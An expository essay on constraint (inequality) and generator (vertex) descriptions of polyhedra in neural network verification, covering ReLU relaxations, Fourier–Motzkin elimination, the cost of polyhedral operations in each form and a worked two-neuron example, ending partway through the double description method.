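# Generator and constraint descriptions of polyhedra in neural network verification

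## Two ways to describe the values a network layer can take

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a given set. Testing cannot settle this because the sets are far too large. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2019) let each of the 84 brightest pixels in a picture of a handwritten 8 become brighter independently, which gave more than 10^1154 possible images. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, therefore has to handle the whole set at once. Verifiers commonly start with a description of the allowed inputs and compute from it, layer by layer, a description of the values the network can produce.

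These sets are usually polyhedra, which are flat-sided sets in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A polyhedron can be described by a list of linear inequalities that bound it or by a list of points and directions that generate it. The choice matters because one list can be far longer than the other, and because a computation that is trivial on one can be very slow on the other. Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs brought polyhedra into the analysis of ordinary computer programs, and *Possibly Not Closed Convex Polyhedra and the Parma Polyhedra Library*, by Bagnara, Ricci and colleagues, traces that work up to the software libraries of its day. The trade-off is sharper for neural networks because every layer combines a step that is easy with points and a step that is easy with inequalities.

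### Networks, properties and proofs

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, z = Wx + b, where x holds the outputs of the previous layer, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. It then applies an activation function to each coordinate of z. Most verification methods assume the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged (the neuron is active) and sets negative values to 0 (the neuron is inactive). A ReLU layer is linear in any region where no coordinate of z changes sign, so the whole network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) build their tool, *SyReNN*, on this property. It also means that a polyhedron of inputs produces a finite union of polyhedra as outputs, which is why polyhedra fit ReLU networks so well.

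In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) frame verification as the question of whether f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X, where f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs and Y is the set of safe outputs. For the robustness of an image classifier, X contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε at each pixel, and Y contains every output in which the correct label has the highest score. Linear inequalities describe both sets.

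A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it eventually proves every true property. Liu and colleagues add that a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and that every violation it reports is real. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verifiers for safety, and warns that heuristics inside sophisticated solvers may break soundness even when the method is sound in theory.

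Exact verification searches for an allowed input with an unsafe output. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm needs exponential time on some networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues and found that the problem is already hard for a single layer. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) found the same for networks only four neurons wide. Sälzer and Lange also traced the difficulty to choosing which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Once that pattern is fixed, all remaining conditions are linear, and the problem becomes a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints), which can be solved in polynomial time. Finding the right pattern is hard because n neurons have up to 2^n of them.

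Many verifiers avoid the patterns by giving up exactness. They replace the graph of the ReLU with a relaxation, a larger and usually convex set that contains the graph. If a neuron's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the neuron is an unstable ReLU, and its smallest convex relaxation is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) describes this triangle by three inequalities. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation. The result is an abstract set, which is described by finitely many numbers and contains every value the layer can take and possibly some that it cannot. If the abstract set of outputs lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive, since that part may consist entirely of values that never occur.

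How much precision this loses depends on the shape of the abstract set. Gehr and colleagues give an example with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, contains nine points with integer coordinates, while the smallest polyhedron contains five. The map (x1, x2) → (2x1 − x2, x2) sends all four points to points whose first coordinate is at least −2. The polyhedron is tight enough to prove this, but the box is not, because it contains (0, 3), which maps to (−3, 3).

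Verifiers regain completeness with branch and bound. They split the problem into cases, compute bounds in each, and split again where the bounds are too loose. As *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, a split usually fixes one neuron as active in one case and inactive in the other. Within each case that neuron is linear and its relaxation error disappears.

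### The two descriptions

A constraint description, or H-representation (H for half-space), presents a polyhedron as the solutions of finitely many linear inequalities:

P = {x : Ax ≤ b}.

Each row of A, with its entry in b, gives an inequality that restricts P to one side of a flat boundary. A facet is a face one dimension lower than the polyhedron, such as an edge of a polygon or a flat side of a solid. If P has full dimension, its description needs one inequality for each facet, and any others are redundant.

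A bounded polyhedron is a polytope, and for a polytope there is also the vertex list, or V-representation. It names the corner points v1, …, vn and takes all their weighted averages:

P = {λ1v1 + … + λnvn : λi ≥ 0, λ1 + … + λn = 1}.

A polytope P is the convex hull of its vertices, the smallest convex set that contains them. Each point of P is a weighted average of the vertices, with nonnegative weights (λ1, …, λn) that sum to 1. *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes* (Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler, 2017) notes that these weights range over a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and that the vertex list defines an affine map from the simplex onto P. A vertex list can therefore be used to generate points of P, while a list of inequalities can be used to check whether a given point belongs to P.

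An unbounded polyhedron also needs rays, which are directions in which one can travel for ever without leaving the set. The full generator description is

P = conv(v1, …, vn) + {μ1r1 + … + μsrs : μj ≥ 0},

where conv stands for the convex hull and the plus sign means that one adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The Minkowski–Weyl theorem, in the form that Fukuda (2022), in *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation*, gives, is that a set has a constraint description if and only if it has a generator description. No polyhedron is out of reach of either form. Fukuda adds that, if the polyhedron has full dimension and at least one vertex, the shortest list of each type is unique, apart from the scaling of inequalities and rays. The length of each list is therefore a property of the set, and no cleverer choice of inequalities or points can shorten it.

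A diamond in the plane shows the correspondence. Its vertex list is (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2). Its constraint description is

z1 + z2 ≤ 2, z1 − z2 ≤ 2, −z1 + z2 ≤ 2, −z1 − z2 ≤ 2,

or |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 for short.

The literature uses the word "generator" for different things. Müller and colleagues use it for vertices, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and for rays, whose weights can be any non-negative number. Bagnara and colleagues caution that the points in a generator description need not be corners. A half-plane, for example, has no corners, but its description contains at least one point and three rays. Liu and colleagues use "generator" for the fixed vectors of a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of such vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The diamond is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both vectors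 end at the midpoint of an edge, and the corners appear only when both coefficients are 1 or −1. Calling these vectors "zonotope vectors" distinguishes them from vertices and rays.

### Neither list is always the shorter one

In two dimensions the choice of description hardly matters, since a polygon has as many edges as corners. In higher dimensions the number of inequalities and the number of vertices can differ greatly. For example, the d-dimensional cube, defined by −1 ≤ xk ≤ 1 in every coordinate, needs only 2d inequalities but has 2^d vertices, which are the points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1.

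The counts are reversed for the cross-polytope, which is the octahedron in three dimensions. It is the convex hull of 2d points, each with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero. Its constraint description has 2^d inequalities of the form ±x1 ± x2 ± … ± xd ≤ 1, one for each choice of signs.

| Polytope in d dimensions | Inequalities | Vertices | Inequalities, d = 10 | Vertices, d = 10 |
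|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 2d | 2^d | 20 | 1,024 |
| Cross-polytope | 2^d | 2d | 1,024 | 20 |
| Simplex | d + 1 | d + 1 | 11 | 11 |

The symmetry between the cube and the cross-polytope is an example of polarity, an operation that Henk and colleagues describe. For a polytope with the origin in its interior, polarity turns each vertex v into the inequality v · x ≤ 1 of another polytope, and each facet into a vertex of that polytope. Every such polytope with few inequalities and very many vertices therefore has a counterpart with few vertices and very many inequalities.

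Both shapes occur in verification. Images in MNIST, the standard test collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel may change by up to ε on its own, the allowed images form a 784-dimensional box with 1,568 inequalities and 2^784 vertices, a 237-digit number of vertices that no computer can store. If instead the total change over all pixels may not exceed ε, the set is a cross-polytope, with 1,568 vertices and 2^784 inequalities. Both ways of measuring a disturbance lead to linear constraints, which is why Liu and colleagues mention them as common choices, but the cross-polytope needs far more constraints than the box.

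Which description is shorter also depends on the dimension of the set. A line segment between two 784-pixel images can be described by two points, but describing it with constraints takes 783 independent equations for the line and two inequalities for the ends. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose vertices partly for this reason, since their tool examines one- and two-dimensional slices of the input space, which remain low-dimensional even in layers with hundreds of neurons.

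For some polytopes, both the vertex list and the facet list are too long to be useful. One example is the product of a d-dimensional cube and a d-dimensional cross-polytope, which is the set of all pairs (p, q) with p in the cube and q in the cross-polytope. The vertex counts of the two polytopes multiply and their facet counts add, so the product has 2d · 2^d vertices and 2d + 2^d facets. Both numbers are exponential in d, although the product can be defined in a few lines of text.

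### What a verifier has to do with a set

The length of a list would matter less if a verifier wrote it down only once. In fact the verifier has to transform the set at every layer. The procedure of Gehr and colleagues, together with the bounds that most verifiers compute along the way, comes to six operations:

1. Affine image. From P, compute the set of all Wx + b with x in P.
2. Split by the sign of a neuron. Cut P into the part with zi ≥ 0 and the part with zi ≤ 0. The parts share the boundary zi = 0, which does no harm, since the ReLU gives 0 there on either side.
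3. Image under ReLU on each piece. The active piece stays as it is; on the inactive piece, coordinate i becomes 0.
4. Joining of pieces. Find one convex set that contains both results.
5. Linear bounds. Find the largest value of a linear function c · x on P. As a function of c, this largest value is the support function of P. Applied to a single neuron, it shows whether the ReLU is unstable and needs a split at all.
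6. Emptiness check. Decide whether the final set has any point in common with the unsafe outputs.

Neither description makes all six cheap: inequalities suit the split, for instance, and points suit the join.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to go through all of them by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and its neurons compute

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y1 = max(0, z1), y2 = max(0, z2).

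The square and the two sums are the first layer of an example in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019). The property to prove is y1 + y2 ≤ 2.5.

The affine image of the square is the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. In the vertex description, the map z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 sends the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which are the corners of the diamond. In the inequality description, |z1| + |z2| = |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 2 and the image lies inside the diamond. The image fills the diamond because each point (z1, z2) in it comes from the point x1 = (z1 + z2)/2, x2 = (z1 − z2)/2 in the square.

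Both neurons are unstable, so the signs of z1 and z2 cut the diamond into four triangles. Where both are non-negative, the ReLU changes nothing, and the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) stays in place. Where z1 is non-negative and z2 is not, y2 becomes 0 and the piece collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The mirror-image piece collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2), and the piece with two negative coordinates shrinks to the origin. Both segments and the origin already belong to the triangle. The exact image is therefore that triangle:

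y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0, y1 + y2 ≤ 2.

In this example the join adds no false points, but the pieces generally form a non-convex set, and a single convex set containing them is larger than their union. Gehr and colleagues accept this loss of precision to keep the number of pieces manageable. They split on one neuron and join the two results before moving to the next, so the number of pieces does not double with each neuron.

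The largest value of y1 + y2 on the triangle is 2. The network reaches it whenever x1 = 1, because then y1 + y2 = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2). The triangle has no point with y1 + y2 > 2.5, so the emptiness check succeeds and the property holds. If the property were y1 + y2 ≤ 1.9, the triangle would contain a counterexample, such as the output (1, 1), which the network produces from the input (1, 0).

Interval bounds, the simplest abstract sets, fail on this network because they record only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], so both y1 and y2 lie in [0, 2], and the best available bound on y1 + y2 is 2 + 2 = 4. This bound is sound but too weak to prove the limit of 2.5. The corner (2, 2) would require z1 = z2 = 2 and hence x1 = 2, twice the largest allowed input. The intervals omit the connection between the two neurons, z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2. Adding the inequality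 z1 + z2 ≤ 2 restores enough of this connection to prove the property, provided that the verifier then treats the two ReLUs exactly. The four corners of the diamond contain the same information.

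## What each operation costs in each description

The diamond has four corners and four inequalities, so every operation on it is quick in either form. In higher dimensions, the time an operation takes depends on the length of the list and what the operation does to it. *Implementation of Polyhedral Operations in CORA 2024* (Wetzlinger, Kotsev and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly every operation in both forms for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for computing with sets, and expresses many of the running times as a number of linear programs. Let d be the dimension, h the number of inequalities and m the number of points in a vertex list. LP(p, q) is the time needed to solve a linear program with p variables and q constraints, which is polynomial in p and q.

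The computation each operation takes is measured here relative to the length of the list, assuming the list is already given. *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) measures it relative to the dimension instead, and so counts the convex hull of two vertex lists as exponential, although it only requires joining the lists. The two accounts are consistent because the lists themselves can have exponentially many points in the dimension.

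### Bounds and emptiness

The support function is quick to compute in both forms. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex, so for a vertex list we can evaluate the function at all m points, in time proportional to dm. For inequalities, we can find the maximum by solving one linear program, LP(d, h). On random polytopes with 2.5 to 3 inequalities per dimension, CORA took about 5 milliseconds to do this in 50 dimensions.

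Emptiness is immediate for a vertex list, because the set is empty only if the list is. A list of inequalities can look harmless and still have no solution, and finding out takes one linear program. The proof of emptiness is short, however. By Farkas's lemma, Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are weights y ≥ 0, one for each inequality, with

Aᵀy = 0 and b · y < 0.

The weights prove that the system has no solution, because multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ b · y, which is false. The substantive part of the lemma is the converse, that such weights exist whenever there is no solution. Anyone can check the weights with a few multiplications, whatever solver produced them.

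For example, the small network's outputs satisfy y1 + y2 ≤ 2, and an output that breaks the property would also satisfy −y1 − y2 ≤ −2.5. Adding the two inequalities with weight 1 each gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no such output exists.

A verifier's final step is to check whether the intersection of the output set with the unsafe set is empty. Testing a vertex list for emptiness is trivial, but this does not help much here because one would first need the vertices of the intersection. A linear program avoids the need for them. If the output set has a vertex list and the unsafe set has inequalities, the program determines whether there are weights λ for which the weighted average of the vertices satisfies the inequalities. Wetzlinger and colleagues give similar programs for two vertex lists and for two lists of inequalities, so a single linear program can decide whether two polytopes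 intersect in every combination of descriptions.

### Vertices go forward, inequalities go backward

An affine layer computes z = Wx + s, where s is the bias (b is already used in the inequalities). If P has vertices v1, …, vm, its image is the convex hull of Wv1 + s, …, Wvm + s, even if W is not invertible. Computing these points takes time proportional to mdr, where r is the number of neurons in the new layer. Some of them may not be vertices of the image, but the description is still correct.

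Inequalities have the same freedom in the opposite direction. Suppose that Az ≤ b describes a set of values z after the layer. The preimage is the set of all x that the layer sends into it, and substitution gives its description at once:

A(Wx + s) ≤ b, or (AW)x ≤ b − As.

Again W can be any matrix. The same holds for a single linear function. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) states for support functions that the largest value of ℓ · z on the image of a set under W equals the largest value of (Wᵀℓ) · x on the set itself. We can therefore bound z1 + z2 in the small network without computing the diamond. The function pulls back to 2x1, whose largest value on the square is 2. Verifiers that use back-substitution repeat this step through many layers.

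Pushing inequalities forward is easy only if one can solve for x. If W is square and invertible, then x = W⁻¹(z − s), and substitution gives h new inequalities in time proportional to hd². In the small network, x1 = (z1 + z2)/2, so the side x1 ≤ 1 of the square becomes the side z1 + z2 ≤ 2 of the diamond. If a layer has more neurons than the previous one, one can still recover x from z as long as the columns of W are linearly independent, and the description gains r − d equations that confine z to the image of W.

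The image is harder to describe with inequalities when W maps many different x to the same z, as it must in any layer with fewer neurons than the one before. The image consists of all z for which at least one allowed x maps to it, and writing this set with inequalities in z alone requires eliminating the variables that z does not determine. In a layer that goes from 784 pixels to 100 neurons, there are at least 684 variables to eliminate.

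Vertex lists have the mirror-image problem with preimages. The map

x → (1 + x1, 1 − x1, …, 1 + xd, 1 − xd)

takes d coordinates to 2d. In the larger space, consider the simplex of all points with non-negative coordinates that sum to 2d. It has 2d vertices, each with one coordinate equal to 2d and the rest zero. The coordinates of the mapped point always sum to 2d, so the point lies in the simplex exactly when every xi is between −1 and 1. The preimage of the simplex is therefore the cube. For d = 20, a list of 40 vertices turns into one of 1,048,576.

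### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

To project a polyhedron given as a vertex list, we delete the unwanted coordinates from each point. For inequalities, the standard method is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time. Fourier proposed it in 1827 and Motzkin proposed it again in 1936. Zaffanella (2017) notes in *On the Efficiency of Convex Polyhedra* that libraries which store only constraints typically still build on it.

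Khanna (2026), in *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination*, describes the step and proves it correct. To eliminate a variable t, the step sorts the inequalities by the sign of t's coefficient. Each of the p inequalities with a positive coefficient gives an upper bound on t, and each of the q inequalities with a negative coefficient gives a lower bound. A suitable t exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound. The step therefore replaces these p + q inequalities with pq new ones of the form "this lower bound ≤ that upper bound", and keeps the inequalities without t. If t has only upper bounds or only lower bounds, there are no pairs, so the step drops the inequalities that contain t.

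Here is the method at work on a roundabout description of the diamond. Introduce two extra variables, t1 and t2, which limit the size of z1 and z2:

z1 ≤ t1, −z1 ≤ t1, z2 ≤ t2, −z2 ≤ t2, t1 + t2 ≤ 2.

The variable t1 has one upper bound, 2 − t2, and two lower bounds, z1 and −z1. Eliminating it leaves

z1 + t2 ≤ 2, −z1 + t2 ≤ 2, z2 ≤ t2, −z2 ≤ t2.

Now t2 has two upper bounds, 2 − z1 and 2 + z1, and two lower bounds, z2 and −z2. The four pairs are

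z1 + z2 ≤ 2, z1 − z2 ≤ 2, −z1 + z2 ≤ 2, −z1 − z2 ≤ 2,

which is the usual description of the diamond. In two dimensions the detour saves nothing, since it begins with five inequalities and ends with four.

In d dimensions, the same construction describes the cross-polytope with 2d + 1 inequalities: |xi| ≤ ti for every i, and t1 + … + td ≤ 1. Eliminating ti combines its two lower bounds with every inequality derived from the sum. This doubles the number of those inequalities, so after d steps there are 2^d. For d = 20, 41 inequalities become 1,048,576. Each defines a facet of the cross-polytope, so no algorithm could return a shorter list.

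*Lifting for Simplicity* (Fawzi, Gouveia and colleagues, 2020) calls the higher-dimensional set a lift and uses the cross-polytope (with the sum equal to 1) as its first example. Both ordinary descriptions are long for another of its examples, the permutahedron, which is the convex hull of all rearrangements of (1, 2, …, n). For n = 10 it has 3,628,800 vertices and 1,022 facets, but it is the projection of a polytope with 100 facets.

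A lift is useful because a verifier can often keep the extra variables. A linear function has the same maximum on the lift as on its projection, so a linear program with 41 inequalities can bound any linear function on the 20-dimensional cross-polytope. The projection is also empty exactly when the lift is. A verifier that needs only bounds and emptiness checks therefore never has to compute the projection, and star sets are one way to take advantage of this.

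### Redundancy during elimination

The cross-polytope is unusual in that it needs all the inequalities that the method produces. Usually most of them are redundant. If half of h inequalities bound a variable from above and half from below, one step yields h²/4 inequalities, the next can square that number again, and Khanna shows that k steps can produce up to

4(h/4)^(2^k)

inequalities. With h = 20 and k = 4, this bound is about 610 billion.

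The projection itself needs far fewer inequalities. Every inequality that holds on it follows from weighted sums of the original inequalities in which the k eliminated variables cancel. This cancellation imposes k equations on the weights, so sums of at most k + 1 original inequalities are enough to produce all the others. In the same example, there are 21,699 ways to choose up to k + 1 of the h original inequalities, so the projection needs at most that many. The number of inequalities the projection needs can thus grow exponentially with the number of eliminated variables, while the number the plain method produces can grow doubly exponentially.

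Closing this gap requires deleting redundant inequalities during the elimination. The exact test solves one linear program per inequality. It maximises the inequality's left-hand side subject to all the others, and deletes the inequality if the maximum does not exceed its right-hand side. Testing the whole list once takes time h · LP(d, h), where h is now the length of the list produced by the last step. According to Jing, Moreno Maza and Talaashrafi (2018), in *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination*, Leonid Khachiyan explained how such tests reduce the whole elimination to singly exponential time. Their own algorithm produces a minimal list using only matrix arithmetic, and it outperformed the methods based on linear programming in their experiments.

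A test by Jean-Louis Imbert also finds redundant inequalities, with very little computation. It records the original inequalities from which each new one descends. After k steps, an inequality with more than k + 1 such ancestors is redundant. The test misses many redundancies, which linear programs can then find. Khanna shows that this combination can delete inequalities that are needed unless one restarts the records after every round of linear programs. In an example with four inequalities, the linear programs delete one inequality because two others imply it. At the next step, Imbert's test deletes the combination of those two because its records still include the deleted inequality. No inequality survives, although the true projection is a half-plane. This mistake can't make a verifier accept a false property, since removing inequalities only enlarges the set, but it can make the proof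 of a true one fail.

Even with exact clean-up, the method is slow on problems that are tiny compared with neural networks. Khanna eliminated 12 of 15 variables from six random polytopes with 44 to 56 inequalities each. The results had only 5 to 14 inequalities, but the runs took between 5 minutes and 15 hours with a fixed order of elimination. Trying every remaining variable at each step, and eliminating the one that left the fewest inequalities after clean-up, cut the elapsed time by a factor of 6 to 25, using many processor cores in parallel. The usual rule of thumb, which eliminates the variable that produces the fewest inequalities before clean-up, did worse than a random order on large instances.

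### Intersections, hulls and sums

Combining the inequality lists of two polyhedra describes their intersection, and combining their vertex lists describes the convex hull of their union. Computing the vertices of an intersection from two vertex lists is NP-hard, and so is computing the inequalities of the convex hull of a union from two inequality lists. Polarity exchanges the two operations, and therefore also exchanges these two hard problems.

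The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For example, it describes the values of a layer after an independent error is added to each neuron. With vertex lists, one adds every pair of vertices, which takes time proportional to d · m1 · m2 and gives m1 · m2 points, many of them redundant. With inequalities, listing the facets of the sum is NP-hard, as Tiwary (2008) proved in *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*. The possible length of that list is only part of the difficulty. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) also credits Tiwary with proving that deciding whether a proposed polytope, given by inequalities, equals the hull or the sum of two others is NP-complete.

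Both operations are projections in disguise. The sum of P1 and P2 is the set of all z = x + y with x in P1 and y in P2, and this description has only h1 + h2 inequalities until one eliminates d variables from it. If P1 = {x : A1x ≤ b1} and P2 = {x : A2x ≤ b2} are polytopes with at least one point each, their convex hull consists of all x = y1 + y2 with

A1y1 ≤ λb1, A2y2 ≤ (1 − λ)b2, 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

Here y1 is a point of P1 scaled by λ, and y2 is a point of P2 scaled by 1 − λ. The list is short again, and most of the computation goes into removing y1, y2 and λ.

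Wetzlinger and colleagues timed these operations in CORA on polyhedra described by lists of inequalities. In 50 dimensions, applying an invertible matrix took about a millisecond and applying a singular one took about a second. The Minkowski sum took 0.1 seconds in four dimensions and more than 10 seconds in ten. A singular matrix that reduces the dimension by only one needs just one elimination, but a Minkowski sum always needs as many eliminations as the space has dimensions.

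Tools often compute a larger set instead of the exact one because it is faster. To enclose the hull of two sets described by inequalities, CORA fixes a list of directions in advance, computes the support function of both sets in each direction, and uses the larger value as the bound. This takes two linear programs per direction, and how tightly the result encloses the hull depends on the directions. Müller and colleagues also use fixed directions for projection. They regard the exact projection of a layer's polytope onto a few neurons as generally intractable, so they enclose it with bounds in 3^k − 1 directions for a group of k neurons, or 26 for three neurons.

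### Containment

How much work it takes to check whether a polytope P lies inside a polytope Q depends on how each is described. If P is given by vertices and Q by inequalities, we substitute every vertex into every inequality, which takes time proportional to dmh. If both are given by inequalities, each inequality of Q requires one linear program to find the largest value of its left-hand side on P. If both are given by vertices, each vertex of P requires one linear program to look for weights that make it an average of the vertices of Q. These checks are manageable because it is enough to test each vertex of P or each inequality of Q, and in all three cases we have at least one of those lists.

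In the remaining case, P is given by inequalities and Q by vertices. A direct check would go through the vertices of P and the facets of Q, but there can be exponentially many of both. Robert Freund and James Orlin proved in 1985 that this problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. A "no" answer still has a short proof, which consists of a vertex of P outside Q and multipliers from Farkas's lemma showing that this vertex is not a convex combination of Q's vertices. Villanueva and Houska (2026), in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete*, restate the theorem and point out that it holds even when P is a cube.

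*Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes* (2014) adds that the problem stays hard when Q is an affine image of a cross-polytope. Let Q consist of all points Mu with |u1| + … + |ud| ≤ 1, for an invertible matrix M. A point x lies in Q if and only if the absolute values of the coordinates of M⁻¹x sum to at most 1. This sum is a convex function of x, so on the cube it is largest at a corner. The difficulty is finding which of the 2^d choices of signs gives the largest sum, much as exact verification requires finding the right activation pattern. In a fixed dimension, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

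The hard case does not arise in an ordinary robustness proof, because the safe set Y is given by inequalities. It can arise when a tool compares two computed sets, or when a network controls a machine and the goal is to prove that the machine never leaves a given region. Villanueva and Houska study a linear version of the second problem. A set of states is control invariant if every state in it has an allowed control that keeps the next state in the set. If the set is given by its vertices, it is enough to find such a control at each vertex by linear programming, because the states that have such a control form a convex set. If the set is given by inequalities, deciding whether it is control invariant is coNP-complete. The proof reduces Freund and Orlin's containment problem for a cube to this problem.

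A point in a vertex list is redundant if it lies in the convex hull of the others, which one linear program can check. Kaibel and Pfetsch observe in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* that either description can therefore be made minimal in polynomial time. CORA instead removes redundant points with the Quickhull algorithm, whose running time also depends on the number of facets. This took 0.8 seconds in ten dimensions and more than 10 seconds in twenty, while removing redundant inequalities from the twenty-dimensional polytopes took 0.05 seconds.

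### The costs side by side

In the table, "exponential" means that the shortest correct answer can be exponentially longer than the input. The matrix W has r rows and d columns. The table omits constant factors.

| Operation | Inequalities | Vertex list |
|---|---|---|
| Affine image, W invertible | hd² | md² |
| Affine image, W loses dimensions | exponential (projection) | mdr |
| Preimage under any W | hdr | exponential |
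| Projection | exponential | delete coordinates |
| Intersection | join the lists | NP-hard |
| Convex hull of a union | NP-hard | join the lists |
| Minkowski sum | NP-hard | d · m1 · m2 |
| Support function | LP(d, h) | dm |
| Emptiness | LP(h, d) | immediate |
| Containment in a set with h2 inequalities | h2 · LP(d, h) | d · m · h2 |
| Containment in a set with m2 vertices | coNP-complete | m · LP(m2, d) |
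| Removal of redundant items | h · LP(d, h) | m · LP(m, d) |

### The conflict inside a ReLU layer

For an unstable neuron i, the cut at zi = 0 favours inequalities, since each piece keeps the old list and gains one new entry, zi ≥ 0 or zi ≤ 0. Setting coordinate i to 0 on the inactive piece favours vertices. The matrix that does it is the identity with one diagonal entry replaced by 0, so it is singular, and for inequalities the step amounts to eliminating zi and then adding the equation yi = 0. The piece of the diamond with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 shows both versions. Its inequalities are

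−z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0, z1 − z2 ≤ 2.

The only upper bound on z2 is 0 and the only lower bound is z1 − 2, so eliminating z2 gives z1 ≤ 2. Together with −z1 ≤ 0 and y2 = 0, this describes the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). In the vertex description, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, −2), and the operation sets the second coordinate of each to 0. The third corner becomes (0, 0), the same as the first, so the result is the same segment.

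A single cut of a vertex list is manageable. The new corners lie where edges cross the boundary zi = 0. If the edges are unknown, one can join every vertex on the positive side to every vertex on the negative side and compute where each segment crosses the boundary. With p vertices on one side and q on the other, this gives pq candidates, the same count as in Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Some candidates may be redundant. Cutting the diamond at z1 = 0, for example, produces one candidate, (0, 0), from the pair (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and it is redundant because it lies halfway between the corners (0, 2) and (0, −2).

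Repeated cuts do the damage. The simplex with 2d vertices from the preimage example, whose coordinates u1, …, u2d are non-negative and sum to 2d, becomes a copy of the cube after the d cuts

u1 + u2 ≤ 2, u3 + u4 ≤ 2, …, u2d−1 + u2d ≤ 2,

because the total of 2d forces every pair to sum to exactly 2. Each cut is one more line in a list of inequalities, but together they take the vertex list from 2d to 2^d points.

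Sotoudeh and Thakur faced this conflict between the cut and the affine map when they designed SyReNN, and avoided it by working with polygons. A line crosses a polygon's boundary at only two points, so each cut creates at most two new vertices. They also preferred vertices because of rounding. A small error in a vertex moves one point slightly, but the effect of a small error in an inequality's slope grows with distance along the face, and such errors compound from layer to layer.

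The affine map, setting a coordinate to 0 and the join are all simple edits of the points in a vertex list, and only the cut is difficult, whereas the cut is the only simple operation with inequalities. Vertex lists are still impractical when the starting set is a box of images, because the box has too many vertices to list even before the first layer.

For a fixed activation pattern, a verifier that uses inequalities can avoid the conflict by describing the region in terms of the network's inputs instead of computing its image layer by layer. Each neuron's input is then an affine function of the network's inputs, so every sign condition becomes an inequality on those inputs. For the pattern z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 in the small network, the region is the part of the square with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and the output there is (x1 + x2, 0). Solving one linear program shows that y1 + y2 is at most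 2 on this region. The bounds for the other three patterns are 2, 2 and 0, which proves the limit of 2.5 without projections or joins. This method requires one linear program for every pattern that can occur.

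## Converting one description into the other

A verifier could make every step of a ReLU layer fast by cutting the set as a list of inequalities, switching to vertices for the affine map and the join, and switching back for the next cut. The switch to vertices is called vertex enumeration, and the switch back is called facet enumeration. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026) counts these conversions among the main bottlenecks in program analysis and neural network verification.

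### The double description method

The classic conversion method, which Theodore Motzkin and colleagues published in 1953, keeps both lists at once. It adds the inequalities one at a time and updates the vertices after each, so the two lists always describe the same set. Becchi and Zaffanella (2020), in *PPLite*, describe the update. For a new inequality a · x ≤ b, it runs as follows:

1. Compute a · v for every vertex v. The vertex is satisfied if a · v < b, tight if a · v = b, and violated if a · v > b.
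2. For every satisfied vertex v and violated vertex w that share an edge, compute the point where the edge crosses the boundary a · x = b.
3. Discard the violated vertices, and keep all the others together with the new points.

With s = b − a · v and t = a · w − b, the crossing point is

u = (tv + sw) / (s + t).

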